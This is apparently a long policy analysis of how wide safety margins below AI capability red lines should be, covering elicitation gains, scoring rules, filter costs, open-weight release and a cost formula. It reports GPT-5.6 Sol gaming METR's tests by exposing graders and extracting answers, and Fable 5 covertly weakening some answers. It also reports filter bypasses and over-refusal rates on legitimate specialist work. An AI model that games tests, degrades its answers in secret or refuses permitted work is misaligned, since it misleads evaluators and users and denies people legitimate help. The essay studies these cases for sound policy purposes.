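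Low caps also distort the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster when measured with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra computing. A developer that kept the same cap from year to year would underestimate each new model by more than the last, so its past errors would be smaller than its future ones.

AISI reports that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. It barely improved scores on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. Extra computing may therefore add little to the risk in biology, where a novice learns slowly whether a laboratory step has worked. But HealthBench tests medical conversation, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different scaffold or a better grader might reveal gains there too. None of these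 studies measures help with biological weapons. A later section covers a study in which OpenAI fine-tuned an open-weight model to find its worst-case abilities in biology and hacking.

### How testers count a success

In June, METR (2026) reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. The model had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

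- counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400;
- counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut, so 11.3 hours may be too low, while the 270-hour figure counts work it never did. If a rule set its red line at 40 hours, the length of the projects in METR's template for automated AI research, the model would fall below it by the usual method and above it by either of the others. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before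 publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Letting a model answer more than once also raises its score. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, counting a task as solved if any answer was right. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model learned after each answer whether it was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Hackers usually get that feedback, but someone following a model's instructions for a pathogen gets much poorer feedback, so a score that includes the 25.2-point gain would exaggerate what that person could do.

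### A newer model is a different kind of gain

All the gains in the last three parts came from a fixed model. People often confuse them with progress from one model to the next, which a developer can catch by testing the new model.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved a model's performance by up to 59%. Newer models brought much larger gains. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose almost sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

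Between neighbouring versions of a model, differences in elicitation can matter more than differences between the versions themselves. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites work by METR in which they mattered much more. The comparison of Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 suggests the same. A developer that judges a new release by its small improvement over the last one may miss a much larger gain that better elicitation would have produced in both.

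Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in capability. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The gain came from a different model rather than from better elicitation of the older one, so the older checkpoint's result is weak evidence of what the newer one can do.

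AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer that retests only on the tasks where its last model came closest to danger could therefore miss dangerous gains on other tasks.

The 26-point gain METR reported came from work that only OpenAI could do on GPT-4. Outsiders could do similar work on an open-weight model after it is tested, so the margin for such a model also has to cover some of this gain.

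### Has a cleared model turned out to be dangerous?

None of these studies documents a model that its developer placed below a capability threshold and that someone later pushed above it. The nearest case involves hacking tests that Meta ran. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to the same review, the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled them out.

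This may be the same episode as Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example, which also starts from 5% on Meta's hacking tests. If so, the two count as a single piece of evidence for a margin.

The absence of a confirmed case is only weakly reassuring. Developers rarely publish the score that marks a threshold, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a retested model has crossed it. Testers also have little reason to retest an old model when a stronger one has just come out. When models came close to a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards before anyone had established whether the models had crossed it.

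### Why there is no agreed figure

Estimating how far a model's ability grows after release would take repeated tests on the same tasks, say at release and every six months, with the best techniques known at each date. METR (2026) came closest to this in January, when it estimated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones, which suggests that METR's measurements are fairly stable. But METR had changed both its tasks and its testing software, so the exercise cannot isolate the effect of newer techniques on older models. It also left out the other 19 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available, which prevents outsiders from finding out what earlier tests of those models missed.

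Selection biases the numbers in both directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Davidson and colleagues drew on papers that introduced new techniques, and researchers tend to publish techniques that work, on benchmarks where they work well. An average of such results exaggerates what a typical technique adds to a typical test. But criminals and developers may keep their best methods secret, which leaves those gains out of the literature.

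Several of the tests are also too easy to measure further gains in the strongest models. A model that scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 can show almost no further gain there. In AISI's hacking suite, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks even with the small token budget, so AISI's upper bounds on what they can do are very wide. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. Testers can measure missed gains least well in the strongest models, which come closest to the red lines. Gains are also hard to measure when models are weak. On AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, recent models completed fewer than two of seven steps on average, too few for a better set-up to show much.

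The studies also use different units. Davidson and colleagues measured gains in multiples of training compute, METR in points and hours, and ARC Prize in efficiency relative to people. Even estimates in hours can vary for the same task. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for its 32-step attack in one publication and about 20 in another. Many published scores also leave out the information needed to compare them. According to *Frontier Lag*, most claims in the literature about a model's abilities don't describe how the testers elicited them, so they are claims about only one test set-up.

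Even a good distribution of gains from single techniques would not show how the techniques combine. Majority voting raised Davidson and colleagues' estimate only from 5x to 6x on one maths benchmark, but about 700-fold on a harder one, by the formula they distrusted. They left open how much improvement all the techniques together could provide, and an attacker with a released model would be trying to reach that total.

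## What does a margin that is too wide cost?

A margin that is too wide sets off alerts for models that would never have reached the red line. The developer then has to do whatever the alert requires, with no gain in safety. If that is only closer testing, a false alarm takes a few weeks of work. But the frameworks and laws described so far also call for stronger security against theft, filters on requests and answers, a delayed release, access for approved users only, or no release at all. Researchers have measured the burden of filters fairly well. For most of the other measures, the evidence consists of claims by companies with an interest in the answer.

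Much of the 2026 evidence concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. The alarm about that model was probably justified, because Anthropic's tests found that it could give significant help to somebody developing a biological weapon. The restrictions on it are therefore the normal result of crossing a threshold. A margin that is too wide would put the same restrictions on a model that posed no such danger.

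### Filters are cheap on average

The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic's first version, from January 2025, added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that flagged 0.05%, or about one request in 2,000, when it ran alongside the live product. It first gives every exchange a check that takes very little computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made, then sends only the suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

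The new system costs one-fortieth as much to run as an intermediate version, which cost about 50% more than the first. On those figures, the filter would add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model, though this estimate is rough because Cunningham and colleagues changed the underlying models between versions.

Building filters also takes staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. The company gave no headcount or budget. Developers also seldom publish what protection against theft costs, so legislators lack cost figures for either.

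### Specialists pay most of the price

The average includes all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or software exploits. The filter blocks people who work on these subjects far more often. The 2025 classifiers blocked 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general-knowledge exam and 26% of those from a graduate-level one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

In 2026, several groups tested how often models refuse legitimate specialist work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests that student teams typed while defending live networks in a US college competition. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 141 protein-design prompts, written in sets of three that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used 61 routine tasks from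 published biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards.

| Study | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, March | three from 2024 | 12.2% of all requests; 43.8% of those about hardening a system |
| Weidener and colleagues, May | 19 | 0.1% to 94.6%, depending on the model |
| Wintermute and colleagues, July | 16 combinations of model and scaffold | 7% to 74% of routine tasks |
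| *BioFirewall*, August | three from Anthropic | 0%, 6.6% and 37.6% of harmless sequences |

These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary scientist is refused. A third of the prompts in RefusalBench concern toxins and the most closely regulated pathogens, where some refusals may be right. Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic answers as refusals, and a student who got such an answer could rephrase the request or do the work by hand.

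Software agents are less able to recover from refusals. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design process stops the whole process.

Telling the model that the work is authorised does not help. In the competition data, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, which attackers do use. A developer that wants to let honest specialists through therefore has to verify their identity outside the conversation.

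### Some refusals buy no safety

Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 tasks that hide a real hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that is described in an attached file and turns out to be a toxin. Models refused between 1% and 62% of these, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hidden hazards. One routine task asked for molecules that bind a cobra toxin, the kind of work that goes into antivenom, and the word "toxin" alone could trigger a refusal. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

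Models that refuse more are not reliably better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. In BioFirewall, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%. In RefusalBench, the model that best separated dangerous prompts from benign ones ranked seventh by overall refusals. *BioTIER* (2026), which covers 52 models, likewise concludes that a developer can make a model refuse more high-risk questions without making it refuse more ordinary biology.

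Much of the harm from false alarms therefore comes from crude filters, and developers can reduce it without changing the margin. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model instead (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained the classifier, and two months after launch reported about 85% fewer handovers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) collects users' complaints that harmless requests had set off the filter and sometimes stopped a session midway.

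A later announcement, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities, which the previous filter had blocked. The 60% therefore reflects a looser policy as well as a more accurate filter.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. This is different from the margin in a capability rule, which separates test scores from the red line. The costs of the two add up, because a wide margin below the red line brings more models under the filters, and a wide margin in the filters then blocks more of the harmless requests that each model's users make.

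### Delay and restricted access

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months", so it released the model with a broad filter instead. For most users this was better than waiting, since Anthropic's launch post reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover to the weaker model.

For biology, by contrast, the model in August still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker one, and Anthropic conceded that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company says its own protein designers did parts of their job about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. If that is right, restricting access substantially delays new medicines. But Anthropic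 is describing its own product, a candidate is a long way from a drug, and nobody can yet count the delayed treatments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have responded with programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These programmes reduce the harm of a false alarm for people who qualify, but do little for a student or small laboratory that cannot get through the vetting.

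AI researchers had a different complaint. At launch, Fable 5 secretly weakened its answers to requests about building frontier AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but even safety specialists who usually side with the company objected. Users who know that some answers may be secretly weakened have reason to doubt every answer. Within a day or so, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

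Safeguards can also interfere with the testing that margins depend on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding product recorded a handover from Fable 5 to a weaker model in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have attributed the weaker model's work to Fable 5 and underestimated Fable 5's capability.

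The best-documented loss of access came from a government order. On 12 June the United States placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's filters and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit.

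If Anthropic's account is right, users lost the model for 19 days over an ability that was freely available elsewhere. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique, and admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but it names the models, so its claim can be checked.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't use the cheap safeguards, such as classifiers, because these run on the developer's servers and anybody with a copy of the model can run it without them. The developer also can't take the copies back. People downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in one month of 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*).

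Open release therefore calls for a wider margin, but it also makes each false alarm much more damaging. After a false alarm about a closed model, the developer adds a filter that inconveniences some chemists. A false alarm about an open model prevents its open release if the law requires safeguards that open models can't support.

SB 1047 required developers to protect their models against misuse and dangerous modification, and to provide a way to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model. Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, the company best known for the image model Stable Diffusion, objected that developers of open models can't reliably do either. He also objected that they would have to vouch for a model even after skilled attackers had spent $10 million modifying it. He predicted that few developers, if any, would release open models under the bill.

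Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports the replies. Senator Wiener pointed to amendments that confined the main duties to models the developer controls, and to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter, argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, which terms of service cannot prevent. Both Brooks and Bengio were right, Brooks about how the safeguards would have affected open release and Bengio about the consequences of a mistake. The governor vetoed the bill, so Brooks's prediction was not tested.

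The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, by months on most estimates. This lag helps when a closed model crosses a red line first, because regulators can see what the ability looks like, testers can improve their tests and defenders can repair software before open models catch up. Suppose an open model is six months behind in hacking, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute once estimated. The open model would then handle tasks about 40% as long as the leader's. Six months later, it would reach the leader's old level, and the dangers there would be the same except for whatever defenders had done in the meantime.

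A related argument is that a rule should count only the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. The Fable episode supports this. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the parameters of its Kimi models, so blocking Fable 5 from the task protected very little.

The baseline for comparison, though, has to be the ability attackers can already use without safeguards. A closed model behind strong filters does not make an equally able open model harmless, because the open one lacks those filters. If each open model is allowed to be slightly more capable than the one before, every release adds a little risk and the total has no limit. A rule based on added risk would therefore need a fixed reference point.

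### The complaint about "come close"

In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's margin. It said a developer had to affirm, before testing had begun, that its model would "not come close to possessing a hazardous capability". It added that the developer would have to imagine everything that any user of any app built on the model might do, and could face up to four years in prison for perjury if it got this wrong.

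The bill addressed much of this, since a developer could claim the exemption after training and an honest mistake was not perjury. The Chamber also quoted Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code and uses a chatbot only to polish a phishing email, after which the chatbot's developer might face investigation. But the bill counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a model of the covered size, and a well-written email is not significantly harder to produce without one.

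The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because the bill did not specify how close counts as "come close". A number would have removed the doubt, but critics could then have attacked the width it set. The Chamber opposed the bill outright and did not ask for a number.

The Chamber also claimed that the bill discriminated against startups. The final text covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few startups can afford. Brooks anticipated that answer, arguing that training budgets were growing several-fold a year, so harmless models would soon be covered. Neither he nor the Chamber estimated the cost of complying. Representative Zoe Lofgren had a better objection, that the bill rested on the "underdeveloped science" of AI safety. Underdeveloped science makes any margin hard to set, but it doesn't imply that the right margin is small.

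### Costs that nobody has measured

Some harms of a wide margin come from how people respond to it. The best known is alarm fatigue, as in hospital wards where staff stop reacting to monitors that beep all day. Suppose a regulator sees 20 models a year, one of which would cross the red line. If an alert sounds for four models, including that one, three are false alarms. If the regulator lowers the threshold and the alert sounds for 16, 15 are false alarms, and investigators will learn to expect alerts to be false.

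Evidence of this at AI companies is indirect. The Anthropic employee who played down the 30% forecast for Claude 3 Opus did so partly because he expected new warning lines soon. Staff who expect a line to move have less reason to worry about crossing it.

Frequent false alarms also lead organizations to raise their thresholds. METR and Anthropic have already loosened some of theirs. Each change may have been correct, but a record of false alarms makes it easier to defend a change that isn't justified.

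A very wide margin can also remove the reason to test hard. If nearly every new model crosses the alert threshold, the developer will apply the safeguards whatever the test shows, so careful elicitation won't affect the outcome. Nobody then learns how far the model is from the red line, which a regulator needs to know to set a better margin. A team whose model scores two points over an alert threshold that it thinks is absurdly low will also find it easy to leave out a round of prompting and bring the score below the threshold. I would expect that to be more common than outright cheating, and much harder to detect.

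 Such small omissions would leave no trace in a published score.

A margin that is too wide probably hurts smaller developers most, because a filter takes about as much work to build for ten thousand users as for ten million. Cunningham and colleagues' system went through several designs and more than 1,700 hours of attack testing. Europe's drafters wrote their code with 5 to 15 providers in mind, and a margin wide enough to include companies with less capable models would impose those fixed costs on firms with far less revenue. This is an inference rather than a measurement of those costs.

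### The cost of a miss

The harms from a margin that is too narrow are larger, rarer and even harder to measure. Biosecurity experts who spoke to The Irish Times pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had no AI, and the fear is that AI would make the next such attack easier. University of Cambridge researchers reported in July 2026 that Boko Haram militants had used several commercial chatbots, including to design explosive devices. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told The Irish Times he expects a major AI-related incident within a year, possibly involving a bioweapon. His forecast is no better documented than the Chamber of Progress' warnings about startups.

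A miss would also hurt the people whom false alarms hurt. The Irish Times headline quotes the fear that one mistake would "destroy any remaining trust the public has in science". After a real attack, governments would probably go further than a 19-day suspension.

The closest thing to a record of misses comes from Anthropic's own monitoring. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases between late 2025 and mid-2026. In one, a user linked to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The model refused, and the user tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Anthropic could not determine what the researchers intended, and it withheld their names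 in case the work was legitimate.

The chikungunya refusal therefore counts as a benefit of the margin if the user was planning a weapon, because the filter helped prevent a catastrophe, and as a cost if it obstructed a scientist. Anyone adding up the costs of a margin has to decide how to count such cases before using the formula in the next section.

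## How can the size of a margin be calculated?

A margin is the right size when widening it would do more harm through false alarms than it would prevent by catching more dangers. Calculating that size requires two estimates: how much ability the tests probably missed, and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Both estimates are still rough. In August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was unclear which specific thresholds for AI would be appropriate, let alone which margins. But the arithmetic connecting the two estimates is simple, and anyone can use it to check a proposed margin.

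### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let S be a model's test score, R the red line and G the unelicited gain. The model will cross the red line if G is at least R − S. Let p be the probability that it does.

A regulator can require safeguards or not. If it requires them and the model would have stayed below the line, the cost is Lo, the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of requiring them is therefore (1 − p) × Lo. If the regulator does not require them and the model crosses, the cost is Lm, the cost of a miss, so the expected cost is p × Lm. Safeguards are worthwhile when p × Lm is greater than (1 − p) × Lo, which rearranges to

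p > Lo / (Lo + Lm).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/20, so the regulator should act once there is more than a 5% chance that the gain covers the remaining distance. The margin therefore equals the 95th percentile of G, which puts the alert threshold at the point where 5% of gains would be large enough to cover that distance.

The cost of a miss, Lm, is smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because most models that cross a red line will not cause one and safeguards do not stop every attack. Suppose that releasing a model over the line without safeguards adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $19 billion of damage. The expected harm is $190 million a year. If safeguards would prevent half of it, a miss costs $95 million a year. If unneeded safeguards cost $5 million a year, the ratio of their cost to the cost of a miss is 1 to 19. If they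 cost $50 million a year, because they drive customers away, safeguards are worth their cost only when the chance that the model has crossed the line exceeds 34%.

The same model can therefore need a wide margin for closer testing, which takes few resources, and a narrower one for measures that would block its release.

### A worked example

Suppose gains, in multiples of training compute, follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiples combine by multiplying, so the ratio R/S replaces the difference R − S. Let the median gain be 3x and the standard deviation of the gains' natural logarithms be 0.7. Each percentile of the gains is then 3 × e^(0.7z), where z is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. The margin is about 9.5x at the 95th percentile and 15x at the 99th.

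Both inputs are illustrative. The last column of the table shows the results for the same 3x median with a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance of crossing exceeds | Margin, standard deviation 0.7 | Margin, standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 3x | 3x |
| 4 times | 20% | 5.4x | 7x |
| 9 times | 10% | 7.4x | 11x |
| 19 times | 5% | 9.5x | 16x |
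| 99 times | 1% | 15x | 31x |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | 41x | 124x |

With the narrower spread, Anthropic's original 6x buffer would cover 84% of gains, which is the right size if a miss is about five times as harmful as a false alarm. But only 1.5x remained by the time the next test was due, and 84% of gains would exceed that. A margin that thin makes sense only if a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss. To have 9.5x left after a fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic would have needed a 38x buffer, roughly a year of progress at its own estimate of 35-fold a year.

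Judging by the measured gains, the assumed spread seems reasonable for a good test but too narrow for a poor one. With these inputs, only about one gain in 300 exceeds 20x, yet Davidson and colleagues found some techniques with larger gains. G excludes the gain from any technique the tester already uses. In METR's study of GPT-4, the rough conversion gave about 2x for METR's own improvements and about 10x for the further training that OpenAI did. A 9.5x margin would therefore easily cover METR's improvements to a finished model, but not OpenAI's further training of a raw one.

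### In which unit should a rule state the margin?

The formula works only if S, G and R share a unit. A legislature has at least five to choose from.

| Unit | What the margin absorbs | How an inspector would check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a named test | luck, better prompts and scaffolds | rerun the test with the same settings | models reach the top of the scale |
| Multiple of effective compute | growth during training | audit training records and efficiency estimates | ability rises without more training compute |
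| Length of task completed | growth between models, better elicitation | run tasks that human experts have timed | the test has too few long tasks |
| Elapsed time | growth between tests | check dates and past forecasts | progress speeds up |
| Estimated risk | all of these, plus failing safeguards and more attackers | audit the assumptions behind the estimate | rare events leave no data |

**Points** are the easiest to check, but a rule must specify which tasks are used and how the model is run, as well as the test. CyberGym tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published success rate on all 1,507 of its tasks was about 20%, whereas OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own scaffold. Newer models explain part of the gap, but a 20-point margin means little if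 the developer can choose the version of the test. On Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, models already score about 93%, which leaves almost no room on the scale for a red line above them.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while designing a test, because disputes are much more damaging once the results are known. For the same reason, they should agree in advance on the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

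Anterola and colleagues avoid choosing a score by proposing an alarm that goes off when a model completes AISI's whole 32-step network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per attempt. No model from before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, for which an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The alarm requires the lower end of the interval to be above zero, but this is true whenever a model succeeds even once, so the statistical condition is equivalent to requiring one success.

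For a margin, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than the lower end. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 31%. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that developers compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the threshold, and test further if the interval overlaps the threshold. Using the upper end is safer, and METR already does so.

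**Effective compute** suits training because a company can schedule its tests around a planned run. However, an inspector would have to rely on the company's estimate of how much its methods have improved. The unit also does not count gains that need no training. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone let leading models do tasks seven times as long.

**Task length** has a plain meaning and a fairly steady trend, so a margin measured in it is easy to convert into time. The number of doublings in a margin is its base-2 logarithm. If the red line is 40 hours and the alert threshold is 10 hours, the margin is 4x, or two doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the alert comes eight months before the red line. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which shortens the warning to about six months. If that estimate is right, a regulator who relied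 on the slower one would have two months less than planned to prepare.

This conversion shows when a newer model will probably cross the threshold. It does not apply to a model already on the market, whose capabilities stay the same unless someone finds a better way to use it. Such a discovery can eliminate the margin at once. For example, the sevenfold gain from a larger token budget is greater than the 4x margin.

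Suitable tests for measuring in this unit are also running out. Anterola and colleagues considered using METR's time horizon for one of their thresholds, but judged that it was close to saturation by May 2026.

A margin can be measured in **elapsed time**, which suits setting an expiry date for a test result. An inspector can check whether the date has passed and compare the developer's earlier forecasts with what happened. But a margin set in months becomes too narrow if progress speeds up, which is most likely when the dangerous capability is automated AI research.

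For that danger, Anterola and colleagues propose a red line at any model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. They derive it from two companies' frameworks. Anthropic's policy describes double speed for a year, which gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress. They read OpenAI's as describing five times normal speed for three months, which also gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months.

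One way to measure the speed of AI progress is with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and about 134 days later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16, which would have triggered an alert set at half the red line. A margin matters here because the index covers only past progress. Developers made these gains before they had Mythos Preview to help them, so the model's own contribution shows up only in its successors' scores.

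A margin can't be calculated in any unit if the threshold is defined only in words. Google's framework of September 2025 set its hacking threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes Amazon for requiring its safeguards to prevent "reliable elicitation" of a dangerous ability without precisely defining the term.

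### Starting from a tolerated level of risk

The cost rule limits the expected loss from each model but not the total across models. If 20 models sit just below an alert threshold set at the 95th percentile, the chance that at least one of them crosses the red line is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To limit the total, a government first has to decide how much risk it will accept.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a risk threshold. Under it, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply.

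*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, draws on risk limits from other industries. It cites a survey of the highest tolerated frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, which found limits ranging from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold. The paper tentatively suggests putting the threshold for Anthropic's level 4 somewhere in this range and the threshold for level 3 a hundred times lower.

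That hundredfold gap acts as a margin. Its size follows a convention in other industries, where regulators often set the "broadly acceptable" level of risk a hundred times below the maximum, and isn't based on what AI tests miss.

They also argue that a limit should be absolute. Anthropic had tentatively defined level 4 misuse risk as AI becoming the primary source of risk in an area, so the threshold would move whenever the risk from other sources changed. They cite research estimating that, without AI, the risk of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. If biotechnology raised that to 10%, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before level 4 applied. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the baseline suited it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* allowed some movement, since a level 3 model could return to level 2 if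 defences improved, but other companies' models did not count towards the baseline.

The size of a margin can be calculated from the risk that society tolerates. Suppose that crossing the red line adds 1% a year to the chance of a disaster, and that society tolerates an added risk of one in 10,000 a year. The chance that a model just below the alert threshold has crossed the red line must then be no more than 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, so the margin is the 99th percentile, which is 15x in the worked example. If society tolerates only one in a million, the permitted chance falls to 0.01% and the margin rises to 41x, or 124x with the wider spread.

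It would take about three million years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below one in a million, so the estimate has to come from a model of how attacks happen. Anterola and colleagues built one for hacking. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. From an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion.

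To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. But the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, and the $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers also leave out AI's help to defenders, even though 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing and other simple attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature. They sensibly do not use the dollar figure to trigger their alarm.

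Because risk estimates are so uncertain, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For weapons of mass destruction, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for open-weight models. For self-copying, they would set the threshold several levels before a model gains that ability.

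An alert set halfway to the threshold is easy to write into a rule, but it only covers a doubling of the score. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by changing two settings. A halfway alert can also be far too cautious. On a virology test that Anterola and colleagues discuss, experts score about 22%, so halfway would be 11%. GPT-4o scored about 30% in August 2024, when its developer still placed it below the dangerous level. An alert at 11% would have gone off for every leading model since then, so it would not have helped regulators decide which ones to worry about. Raman and colleagues themselves warn against treating every detectable increase in ability as intolerable.

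### Where the calculation is weakest

The margin depends on rare large gains, for which there is the least evidence. If ten past models have been retested, the chance that all ten gains fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so a regulator who set the margin at the largest of these gains would usually set it too low. The regulator would need 59 retested models to be 95% confident that the largest gain is at least as big as the true 95th percentile, and 299 for the 99th. METR's January exercise covered 14 models. Fitting a curve such as the lognormal requires fewer models, but the margin then depends on which curve is chosen, as the last two columns of the table show.

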